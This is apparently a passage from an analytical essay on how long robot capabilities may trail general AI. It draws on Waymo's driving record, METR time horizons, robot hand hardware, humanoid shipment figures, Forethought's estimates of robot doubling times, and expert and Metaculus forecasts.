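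The remaining failures are mostly in unusual situations. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered active construction zones, and the company then stopped using freeways nationwide (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Waymo had already issued a recall in May, after floodwater washed a car off a road in San Antonio (KEDT, *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026*, 2026). The company now operates in 15 American cities, but people in Los Angeles still can't take a Waymo to the main airport.

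Waymo's cars sometimes passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, and the company sent out a software fix in late 2025. In November 2026 the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the violations had happened after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Errors like this don't average out across a fleet because every car runs much the same software and tends to make the same mistake, though a fix that works also reaches every car.

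### Whether driving is a fair precedent

Driving was in some ways an easier problem than manual work. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Most manual work involves handling objects, while a car only has to touch the road. Roads also have standard markings and written rules, and cars were already a mature product. Even so, it took eleven years to get from public roads to a driverless service. A home robot has to do hundreds of chores rather than one task, so it could easily take longer.

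A driving mistake can kill someone within a second, and a taxi has to keep up with traffic. A robot that folds hotel sheets can work slowly and drop a few. Its makers can therefore put a mediocre robot to work and improve it on the job, as Ambi did with parcels, whereas Waymo's cars had to be very good before the company could remove the driver. Waymo also started before neural networks transformed computer vision and long before general AI models existed, so a company that starts now won't have to wait for those advances.

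The precedent seems a fair guide for robots that work close to people, where rare mistakes can injure someone, but a poor one for robots behind a barrier. Eleven to thirteen years from Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes in April 2025 would be 2036–2038. Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, similarly expect general help at home in 10 to 15 years, but they expect manipulation on assembly lines in only three. Asséo invests in robotics, so he has a reason to be optimistic.

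Driving is also evidence against the idea that machines master logic first. Waymo was selling driverless rides several years before any AI could solve most problems in an International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Time horizons outside software

Progress in different fields can be compared by time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for programming, contest mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon for Tesla's self-driving software took about 20 months to double. A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8 in a year, compared with about 1.5 for one that doubles every 20 months.

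METR calculated the driving figure from reports of how far Teslas went between disengagements, when the human driver takes over. It converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It also assumed a constant failure rate, so the 50 per cent horizon is ln 2, or about 0.69, times the average time between failures. A car that averages 100 minutes between disengagements has a 50 per cent horizon of 69 minutes but a 99 per cent horizon of one minute.

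The comparison probably exaggerates how much slower progress in driving has been. METR took its other figures from benchmarks, which are easy to run and score and so easier to improve on than real work, while the Tesla data came from real roads. Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but it doesn't publish the numbers METR would have needed. On the other hand, owners may switch the software on mainly where they expect it to work well. The data end in 2025, and Tesla has since expanded its driverless taxi service. The number of its autonomous vehicles registered in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November, according to KEDT, but the size of the fleet is weak evidence of how often the cars fail.

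Results on operating a computer by sight give more support to people who expect a short lag between logic and physical skill. Time horizons on these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast. In one test, more than three-quarters of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the model had planned the steps correctly. Robots have a similar weakness, but a skill that starts far behind can evidently still improve quickly.

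General AI models tend to improve at many tasks together, so one number can summarise their progress. Understanding Robots reported in October 2026 that nobody has a comparable measure for robots, whose skill at one task is a poor guide to their skill at the next. In Beijing, the humanoids that outran Usain Bolt's record couldn't stop afterwards and ran into a barrier. Small surprises also matter more in the physical world. One company's robot walked well on almost every surface but tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

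Physical Intelligence's results allow a very rough guess at when robots could handle tasks that last an eight-hour working day. Its robots succeeded about half the time at tasks that take people a few minutes at most, after training on each one. If that amounts to a 50 per cent horizon of two minutes, reaching eight hours would take about eight doublings. That would take 13 years at the pace METR found for Tesla, or less than three at a doubling every four months. Employers would want a much higher success rate, which would require more doublings at either pace. Robots completed Holson's first set of tasks much sooner than he expected but haven't completed any of his second, so his challenges don't yet show which pace is closer.

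## Robot hands, factories and the number of robots

A general AI model that suddenly learned to grasp laundry would remove many of the failures described so far, but it would still be limited by the robot bodies engineers can build. Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot instead of software, gives a rough idea of the problems that would remain. Teleoperated robots are still clumsy, partly because of their hardware. Manufacturers also have to build the robots, and in 2026 there are fewer humanoids in the world than there are people in many towns.

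### What a hand has to do at once

The table compares a human hand with robot hands, using figures from Second Thoughts and Inference Magazine. A degree of freedom is one way a joint can bend or turn.

| | Human hand | Robot hands |
|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | About 24 | Up to 27 |
| Load | 20 kg for an average man | 9 kg (Robonaut 2), 4 kg (Shadow) |
| Touch | About 17,000 receptors | 17 and 94 sensors in two models, thousands in a few fingertips |
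| Wear | Skin heals | Dense touch sensors fail under heavy use |

Robot hands have caught up with human hands on joints but not on the other measures. The strength figures are for Robonaut 2, which NASA unveiled in 2010, so newer hands may be stronger. Still, strong robot fingers are hard to make because small motors are weak. An electric motor's torque, or turning force, is roughly proportional to its volume, so halving a motor's length, width and height leaves it with about an eighth of the torque. But a finger half as long still needs half the torque to press equally hard.

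Engineers make up the difference with gears, which trade speed for force. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the torque by nearly 100, but it multiplies the motor's resistance to being pushed back by 100², or 10,000. A finger built like this hardly gives when it hits something, so the impact can break a wineglass or damage the gears. Some designers put larger motors in the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, but cables stretch and wear.

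Inference Magazine describes several projects, funded by the British agency ARIA, that try to avoid this trade-off. One team is replacing the gearbox with magnets, and another is developing clutches that let several joints share one gearbox. Others are working on materials that contract like muscle, though one of these materials still needs a very high voltage.

Durability gets less attention than dexterity because a short video doesn't show it. Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants the wires in its robots to withstand at least 20 million bends, according to Hindustan Times. A joint that bends every two seconds for 20 hours a day makes 36,000 bends a day and reaches 20 million in about 18 months. At one bend every ten seconds, it takes about seven and a half years. A wire that lasts long enough in a home robot can therefore wear out too soon on a packing line.

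Hindustan Times writes that the top robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, while Second Thoughts finds that none comes close to combining all of a human hand's abilities. Both can be right if "dexterity" means only the range and precision of a hand's movements. The Hindustan Times article also quotes Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, who says robot hands can't match human ones for sensitivity. People can find a single grain of sand by touch and notice small differences in temperature. A robot hand might therefore copy a mechanic's every movement and still fail to start a nut on a bolt behind a panel, where the mechanic works by feel.

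Some jobs don't require a robot hand that can do everything a human hand can. A pair of pincers is enough to move boxes, and a more dexterous hand would only add to the price. Perfect software could also make up for some of the missing sense of touch. Physical Intelligence's robots, for example, have judged force from a wrist camera. Inference Magazine concludes that making the best use of current hardware would let robots do some economically useful tasks, but far from all human work. That seems right, although nobody has measured how much work robots would still be unable to do.

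Batteries are probably a smaller problem. Two-legged robots typically run for a few hours on a charge, but a robot that works for three hours and then spends five minutes swapping its battery loses less than 3 per cent of its time. Overheating is harder to work around because the robot has to slow down or rest.

### Cheaper bodies

One of Righetti's first humanoids cost around $1 million in the mid-2000s. Hindustan Times puts the price of an equivalent machine from a large Chinese maker such as Unitree or AgiBot at about $50,000 today. Much of the drop is recent. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000 at the same exchange rate), halving roughly every 13 months.

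Part of Unitree's price fall may come from selling smaller robots. Unitree shipped more of its G1 than of any other humanoid in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint Research (2026) classes the G1 as a small model. But the cost of making a humanoid also fell, by about 40 per cent between 2023 and 2024, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate cited by Industriemagazin. Two years at that pace would cut costs by 64 per cent, so lower production costs could explain most of Unitree's price fall.

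Robot labour can be expensive even when the robot itself is cheap. Tau Robotics in San Francisco charges $60 an hour to bring a humanoid to clean a customer's home, six times the starting rate for Asimov's human cleaners. Neither price is an ordinary market price, because both companies also want the data.

### Who buys humanoids

Estimates of how many humanoids the industry sold in 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 18,000. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body that counts only robots taller than 140 centimetres and meant for commercial and professional use (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*). The research firm Omdia counted roughly 13,000 (Ngo, 2026, *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*), Counterpoint 16,000 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), and IDC more than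 18,000 (IDC, 2026).

The counts for 2026 also differ. Counterpoint Research found that companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares this with Smart Analytics Global's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Unitree objects to counting AgiBot's wheeled robots as humanoids, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). Whichever count is right, shipments are growing fast and almost all the robots are Chinese.

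Few of them do the work the forecast is about. In Counterpoint's breakdown, 12.8 per cent of humanoid shipments went to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics, or about 3,900 robots in total. Entertainment took 33.6 per cent, research and the production of training data for other robots took 27 per cent, and guiding visitors and similar services took 19 per cent.

Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent of shipments, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Smart Analytics Global and Counterpoint may classify similar robots differently, since a humanoid that a shopping centre hires for a show is arguably both commercial and entertainment. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful here.

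Other evidence suggests factory use is still small. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, said carmakers were testing humanoids in "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). She added that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. In China, state-owned enterprises placed many of the year's orders, which were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), Fortune (2026) reports. The country had over 140 humanoid makers, and its government warned of a bubble.

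Fortune also reports that weak demand is keeping these companies from mass production. The robots are expensive, break easily and work only in tidy surroundings. Perfect software would largely remove the need for tidy surroundings and make the price easier to justify, but the robots would still break easily.

### Five million other robots

Ordinary industrial robots, mostly arms, are far more common than humanoids. About 5 million were in use at the end of 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, about 86 times the federation's own count of humanoids. Companies also bought almost 250,000 professional service robots, mainly to move goods.

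The number of robot arms grew by 9 per cent in 2025, to 5 million, a rate that would double it in about eight years. The increase was about 420,000 robots. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) reports 603,000 new installations, so some 180,000 of these replaced old machines.

Even in factories, people still greatly outnumber robots. The world average is 152 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for every 66 employees, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). South Korea has the most robots per employee, with about one for every nine.

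If perfect robot software appeared tomorrow, these arms would matter more at first than the humanoids. Engineers could add cameras and better grippers to many of them, then give them new tasks with a software update. But the arms are bolted down, often behind fences, in the places companies found easiest to automate, so new software wouldn't let them work elsewhere, such as in a hospital.

### Forethought's doubling time

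Forethought takes robots' skill as given and asks how fast they could multiply if AI controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. The robots would have to make everything that robots are made of, so the robot doubling time also covers factories and other machines.

Forethought makes two estimates, both assuming today's physical technology. One compares what factories are worth with what they produce. According to Forethought's note, American manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Real Value Added by Industry* (2026) puts manufacturing value added that year at about $2.281 trillion in 2017 dollars, and the National Association of Manufacturers' *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) gives an annual rate of $2.895 trillion for the final quarter. FRED's *Current-Cost Net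 Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) shows that the buildings and equipment of all private American business were already worth $127 billion in 1925.

The mistake makes no difference to the ratio:

$$\frac{\$5.4\ \text{trillion}}{\$2.6\ \text{trillion a year}} \approx 2.1\ \text{years}$$

If factories made only more factories, they would take about 2.1 years to produce their own value again. If each new factory started producing at once, growth would compound and the doubling time would fall to ln 2 × 2.1, or about 1.4 years. Real factories take time to build, which cancels some of that gain.

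Forethought then adjusts the two-year doubling time. Construction time and labour costs make that figure too low, but running factories day and night would offset the labour costs. Better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The note's final estimate is roughly one year or less.

The factor of two to four is a guess, and the original ratio omits the mines, power stations and ports that factories need. If every $5.4 trillion of factories needed another $2.7 trillion of these, the same output would take 3.1 years to replace everything. Some output must also go to replacing machines that wear out. The estimate also treats a dollar of biscuits as a dollar of new factory. Excluding food factories would remove their capital as well as their output, so the effect on the ratio is unclear.

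### A robot that pays for itself

The other estimate starts with a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot working day and night does three times as much work, and that AI doubles its productivity, so its work is worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months.

This is too fast, as Forethought acknowledges, because today's price is based on robot makers spreading the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, each year's production needs as much new factory space as all earlier production combined, and the robots have to cover that cost in one year instead of ten.

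The effect is easy to calculate. Let *T* be the doubling time in years and *f* the share of the robot's price that pays for factories and their machines. In thousands of dollars, a robot's work over time *T* has to cover its share of everything:

$$240T = 100(1 - f) + 100f \times \frac{10}{T}$$

The table gives the solutions, in years, for several values of *f*. It also gives them for a robot a quarter as productive as assumed, whose work is worth $60,000 a year.

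| Share of price that pays for factories | $240,000 of work a year | $60,000 of work a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| All | 2.0 | 4.1 |

With full productivity, even the worst case takes only about two years. Forethought adds that rushed construction costs more, but this extra cost also stops mattering much at around two years, so it estimates one to two years. It then halves that estimate because AI would replace the planners and engineers whose pay might make up half of a robot's cost. The result is again about one year or less, though Forethought puts less weight on this method. Near the end of the note, it instead gives "a few years", so one year is best read as the fast end of a plausible range.

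At a quarter of the productivity, the simple payback time rises from 5 months to 20. The doubling time rises less steeply once factories are a large part of the cost, because slower growth leaves more time to pay for them.

Robots today achieve much less than a quarter of the assumed productivity. Rivière and Denain found them 3 to 10 times slower than a person. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day does 83 to 25 per cent of one worker's job, worth about $33,000 to $10,000 a year at the same wage. A $100,000 robot would then take 3 to 10 years to pay for itself, before electricity and repairs. At Unitree's average price of $23,000, it would take 8 months to 2.3 years, if so small a robot could do the work.

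When payback takes this long, durability is crucial. Suppose a robot takes 20 months to earn the cost of another and lasts two years on average. Each month, 120 robots would earn enough to add 6 new ones, and 5 would wear out. The total would grow by less than 1 per cent a month and take about seven years to double. If the robots lasted ten years instead, only 1 in 120 would wear out each month, and the total would double in under 17 months. A more durable hand could therefore speed up growth more than a cleverer one.

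### From thousands to millions

Forethought expects growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. In most industries it examined, total production has to double between one and ten times before costs halve. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings. Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

Going from 100,000 humanoids to 100 million takes about ten doublings. If each doubling takes one year, that is ten years. If the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings, it is 5.4 years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.125). If the doubling time starts at four years instead, the two totals are 40 years and 21.5 years. The timeline therefore depends heavily on the initial doubling time, and none of the estimates can rule out either one year or four.

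Humanoid shipments are already growing faster than this. Counterpoint Research expects more than 50,000 in 2026, 3.1 times the previous year's number, which is a doubling about every seven months. This growth doesn't require robots to build more robots, because the industry is so small that it can draw workers, buildings and machine tools from the rest of the economy without a noticeable effect. Forethought's calculation becomes important only when robot production is large enough to strain those supplies. Until then, makers can expand about as fast as orders and component supplies allow. UBTech, for instance, raised its 2026 target for one series of humanoids from between 2,000 and 3,000 to 5,000.

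The better precedents for the middle stretch are probably other mass-produced goods. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each went through periods of doubling about every two years. People built these in ordinary factories, with the usual delays. If humanoids also doubled every two years, 100,000 of them would become about 100 million in 20 years.

### Factories, parts and materials

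A new factory usually takes one to two years to build, although a company in a hurry can finish one in less than a year. Converting an existing plant may be faster. Carmakers already have buildings, power connections and trained staff, and they make tens of millions of cars a year, each much heavier than a humanoid robot. If robots became very valuable, some of those plants could switch to making them.

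Robot parts are harder to find than factory buildings. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has said nearly all the components in Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, are new and have no supply chain. Musk has an interest in explaining delays, but a custom finger joint does need its own tools and suppliers. Other parts come from industries that are already large. Hindustan Times reports that consumer drones created a market for small, efficient motors and that electric cars have improved batteries.

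The scarcest part limits how fast robot production can grow. If a robot needs 30 precision gearboxes, and gearbox production doubles every two years while everything else doubles every year, robot production will eventually double only every two years. Designers can sometimes substitute another part, as ARIA's teams are trying to do with gears. Forethought acknowledges that one slow-improving type of capital could hold back the whole process.

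This is also why robots assembling robots is a smaller step than it sounds. Rzeczpospolita reports that UBTech has opened a factory where humanoids assemble other humanoids, and industrial arms have helped to build industrial arms for years. But final assembly comes after a long chain of work on metals, magnets, bearings and chips. Forethought imagines a network of factories making parts for one another, and doesn't expect a single robot to copy itself. Robots could multiply without human labor only once every part of that network ran without it.

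Bulk materials are unlikely to be the main limit. Ten million humanoids weighing 70 kilograms each would weigh 700,000 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel the world produces each year. A shortage of the strong magnets used in compact motors is more likely. If each humanoid contained 2 kilograms of them, ten million would need 20,000 tonnes, and new mines and refineries take years to open. Energy limits the number of robots only in the very long run. Forethought estimates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots that use as much energy as a human body.

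Political restrictions may cause robot shortages sooner than a lack of minerals does. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global, and China also dominates the supply of rare-earth magnets. TechRepublic reports that the United States now generally refuses new foreign-made advanced robots the radio approval they need for import or sale, though previously approved models can stay on the market and exceptions are possible. American buyers could therefore wait years for robots that Chinese factories already had in stock.

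## Dated forecasts and how earlier ones turned out

Few forecasters have estimated the lag between general AI and capable robots. Most give a year for one or the other. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, gave both in a 2025 interview. He expected AGI in about 2027 and humanoids that could compete with people at physical work, including plumbing, in about 2030. That implies a lag of around three years.

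The table compares this forecast and others with what had happened by early December 2026. The survey dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2023 survey of 2,778. Each survey date is the year by which the combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do the task, whether or not anybody used them for it. Rodney Brooks scores his own predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026) and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

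| Forecaster | Made | Prediction | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines drive trucks better than people | 2027 | Open, and plausible |
| AI researchers | 2016 | Machines outperform surgeons | 2053 | Open |
| Brooks | 2018 | A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | Not before 2028 | Holding |
| Brooks | 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030–2040 | Open |
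| AI researchers | 2023 | A robot wires a new house | 2040 | No known case |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI proves theorems fit for top journals | 2045 | Apparently reached in 2026 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | 2050 | Claimed in 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2024 | Optimus is useful inside Tesla, then in high production for other companies | 2025, then 2026 | No sign of high production |
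| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | AI is better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open, but far off for manual work |
| Brooks | 2025 | Robots' dexterity stays "pathetic" compared to human hands | Beyond 2036 | Holding |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | Robots do tasks in the real world | 2027 | Open |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 2025 | Humanoids compete with people at physical work | 2030 | Open |
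| A humanoid maker's chief executive | By January 2026 | Humanoids are in 10 per cent of US households | 2030 | Very unlikely |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | January 2026 | Robots have human-level abilities | 2026 | Not met, with weeks left |
| Alex Gajewski, Pantograph | Autumn 2026 | A robot assembles copies of itself | Autumn 2028 | Open |

### Robots by a named year

Altman predicted that 2027 may bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The forecast is so loose that it can hardly turn out wrong, because robots already fold napkins and sort parcels. It would be bold only if "tasks" meant something like general housework.

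Huang's forecast is easier to judge. A humanoid has outrun the best human sprinter, but nobody has announced a robot that can put a duvet in its cover, so robots don't have human-level abilities in the ordinary sense. Huang also has a financial interest in robotics, since Nvidia sells the chips that many robot makers use.

Musk's forecast for 2026 looks wrong too. Smart Analytics Global's figures imply that makers outside China, including Tesla, shipped a combined total of fewer than 600 humanoids in the first half of the year. Tesla may have built more for its own use, but Musk forecast high production for other companies.

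The claim about American homes comes from a chief executive whom Brooks doesn't name. Ten per cent of US households is about 13 million. If worldwide shipments kept growing 3.1-fold a year, the pace Counterpoint expects for 2026, they would total about 6.8 million from 2026 through 2030. Even if all of those robots went to American homes, only about 5 per cent of households would have one.

Growth that fast would be extraordinary. Brooks cites SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches grew by 38 per cent a year for eight years, a rate he considers very high for a complex technology. If humanoid shipments grew at that rate, the five-year total would be about 530,000.

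Some company leaders are more cautious. Brooks cites a December 2025 Wall Street Journal story in which founders of humanoid robot companies tried to lower expectations. One of them, Kaan Dogrusoz of Weave Robotics, compared today's humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s.

Gajewski's forecast is among the most useful because it has a near date and would be hard to meet with a staged film. It still needs a clear definition, because UBTech already has humanoids working on an assembly line for humanoids. The test should be whether one robot can assemble a complete copy of itself from delivered parts without help. The Hindustan Times article that reports his forecast gives a less hopeful outlook for robots in general, in which they start with low-value, undemanding work, perhaps around the home.

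### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. In July 2026 he marked two robot predictions as correct 18 months early. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that no robot in regular use would carry parcels from a vehicle to inside the front door. He knew of no solid demonstration of either skill.

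Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. For example, he predicted that a lab would first demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, and that an expensive product would go on sale no earlier than 2030. In July he had still not seen the demonstration and thought the product date might slip. Physical Intelligence's tests in unfamiliar homes came closer to this than he acknowledges, but its robots rolled on wheels and couldn't have climbed the steps he included in his prediction.

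This record is weaker evidence for a long lag than it appears. A prediction that something won't happen before a certain year can fail only if progress is fast. Someone who had predicted "not before 2100" for every kind of robot would also have a perfect score so far. Only one of Brooks's robot predictions, dexterous hands by 2040, also has a latest date, and he added "I hope!" to it.

Brooks also decides what counts toward his own predictions. He doesn't consider Waymo's cars truly driverless, because they get remote help, but he agreed to count them for his prediction that fewer than 50 large American cities would have driverless taxis before 2028. He also predicted that no driverless taxi in a major city would let passengers choose arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo offers roughly this in San Francisco, so if its cars count here too, that prediction has arguably failed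 already, though Brooks still lists it as open.

His newer prediction, about dexterity beyond 2036, has no agreed test either. He expects robot hands to improve a good deal by then, so people could disagree in 2035 about whether the same robot is "pathetic".

### The order that researchers expected

AI researchers have mostly not predicted that machines would master logical work before physical work. In the 2016 survey, they expected machines to outperform truck drivers by 2027, shop workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. Depending on where they had studied, their median estimate for automating AI research was 80 to 124 years away, or 34 to 83 years after surgery.

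*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar pattern in a panel's 2019 answers. The median forecast was a 55 per cent chance that AI could fold laundry within ten years and a 58 per cent chance that it could assemble LEGO. The median was only 28 per cent for composing a top-40 song and 30 per cent for explaining its own moves in a computer game. Only 16 to 22 people answered each question, so the exact figures mean little.

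The 2023 survey had about 250 answers for each task. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of choosing to try. The researchers thought most of the 39 tasks, including folding laundry, would be feasible within ten years. They expected the following to take longer:

| Task | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 |
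| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | 27 |

Three years before the proofs of autumn 2026, researchers expected a robot to be able to wire a house five years before AI could prove publishable theorems. The survey also asked for an occupation that would be among the last that machines could take over. "Computer and mathematical" jobs were the most common kind of answer, with 91, and no category of manual work was in the top five. This may be partly because the respondents work in computing and understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of an electrician's.

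Roboticists were only slightly more pessimistic than other AI experts about when machines would be able to do everything. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median date of 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among the other experts.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results in this series, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date was 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in the first survey. Only about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents the leading AI companies, which now publish less.

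Researchers surveyed in 2024 put the automation of every occupation at 2098, 56 years after the automation of every task. This gap may partly reflect how people understood the questions, so it isn't a clear forecast of how long machines will take to master the physical world after logic. Grace and colleagues suggested after the 2023 survey that people might think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, but they also gave other possible reasons for such a gap. The occupations question came after questions about particular jobs, and some people may have answered when machines would replace workers, although the survey asked only when machines could. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also treats the occupations date as a forecast of economic deployment, which suggests that the question is easy to misread.

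Small changes in wording have large effects in these surveys. In 2023, half of the respondents named the year by which they thought machines would have a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others estimated the chance for years chosen by the survey, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away. This 17-year difference from wording alone is longer than many forecasts of the lag between machines mastering logic and mastering the physical world.

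### Forecasts of AGI that leave out physical work

Many AGI forecasts don't cover robots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from spring 2026 that defined AGI as outperforming nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If AGI arrives this century, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge work, and gives it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2034.

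Some researchers think AI already meets a looser definition, which is matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. When the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, 22 per cent said such AI existed and another 24 per cent expected it within two years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

Subtracting one survey's date from another's gives absurd results. The institute's experts expect machines to master non-physical work in 2050, and AI Impacts' researchers expect machines to master everything in 2042. Together, these dates would mean that machines master all work eight years before they master non-physical work. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving, and this disagreement is larger than any delay they expect between mastering non-physical and physical work.

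Two organisations that publish AI forecasts differ on whether the same survey covered robots. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the group's median date as 2030 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, "seemingly including robotics". The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey as covering only cognitive tasks. If Epoch's reading is right, half of the group expected machines to overtake electricians and nurses within about five years.

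### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, has two questions that seem to measure the lag. They are about when the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI will appear. Only the general AI needs any physical skill. It must be able to assemble a detailed model car from ordinary instructions, using suitable robot arms or hands.

The median forecasts for weakly general AI and general AI were about 5.2 years apart in August 2025 and 5.6 years apart in November. By late July 2026 the gap had fallen to 4.2 years, with weakly general AI expected in August 2028 and general AI in October 2032. One interpretation is that forecasters expect a lag of about four years, and that the lag is getting shorter.

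The other criteria rule out that reading. Weakly general AI has to pass a fairly basic conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of a school-leaving exam and learn an old Atari game. General AI needs high scores on a broad exam and a programming test. It also has to pass a two-hour conversation test in which judges try to expose it as a machine and can send pictures and sound, according to the rules quoted in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A forecaster who thought robots would build model cars next year might still choose 2032 because of the conversation test.

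A difference between medians also isn't the median difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Future B | 2028 | 2050 | 22 years |
| Future C | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2028 and 2032, four years apart. But the forecaster thinks the wait will probably be one year and might be 22, and gives a four-year wait no chance. On Metaculus, different groups of people also answer the two questions, so the two medians don't describe one set of beliefs.

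The uncertainty around each date is much wider than the gap between the dates. In an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median was April 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from October 2026 to April 2038. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) once had a median of 14 October 2026. By July, before that day passed, forecasters had moved the median almost two years later.

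The medians can also jump for no obvious reason. In copies saved by the Longterm Wiki, the date for general AI moved seven months earlier in 17 days, from April 2033 on 26 February 2026 to September 2032 on 15 March. A fall in the gap from 5.6 to 4.2 years is therefore weak evidence that forecasters have changed their minds about robots. Metaculus could ask them directly how much time will pass between an AI passing the general question's other tests and being able to build the car.

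### Whether the errors differ

Recent expert forecasts about mathematics and programming have mostly been too late. If AI became able to prove publishable theorems in autumn 2026, the 2023 survey's forecast was 19 years too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the following year. The dispute over the prize rules hardly affects this forecast, because it also counts substantial help.

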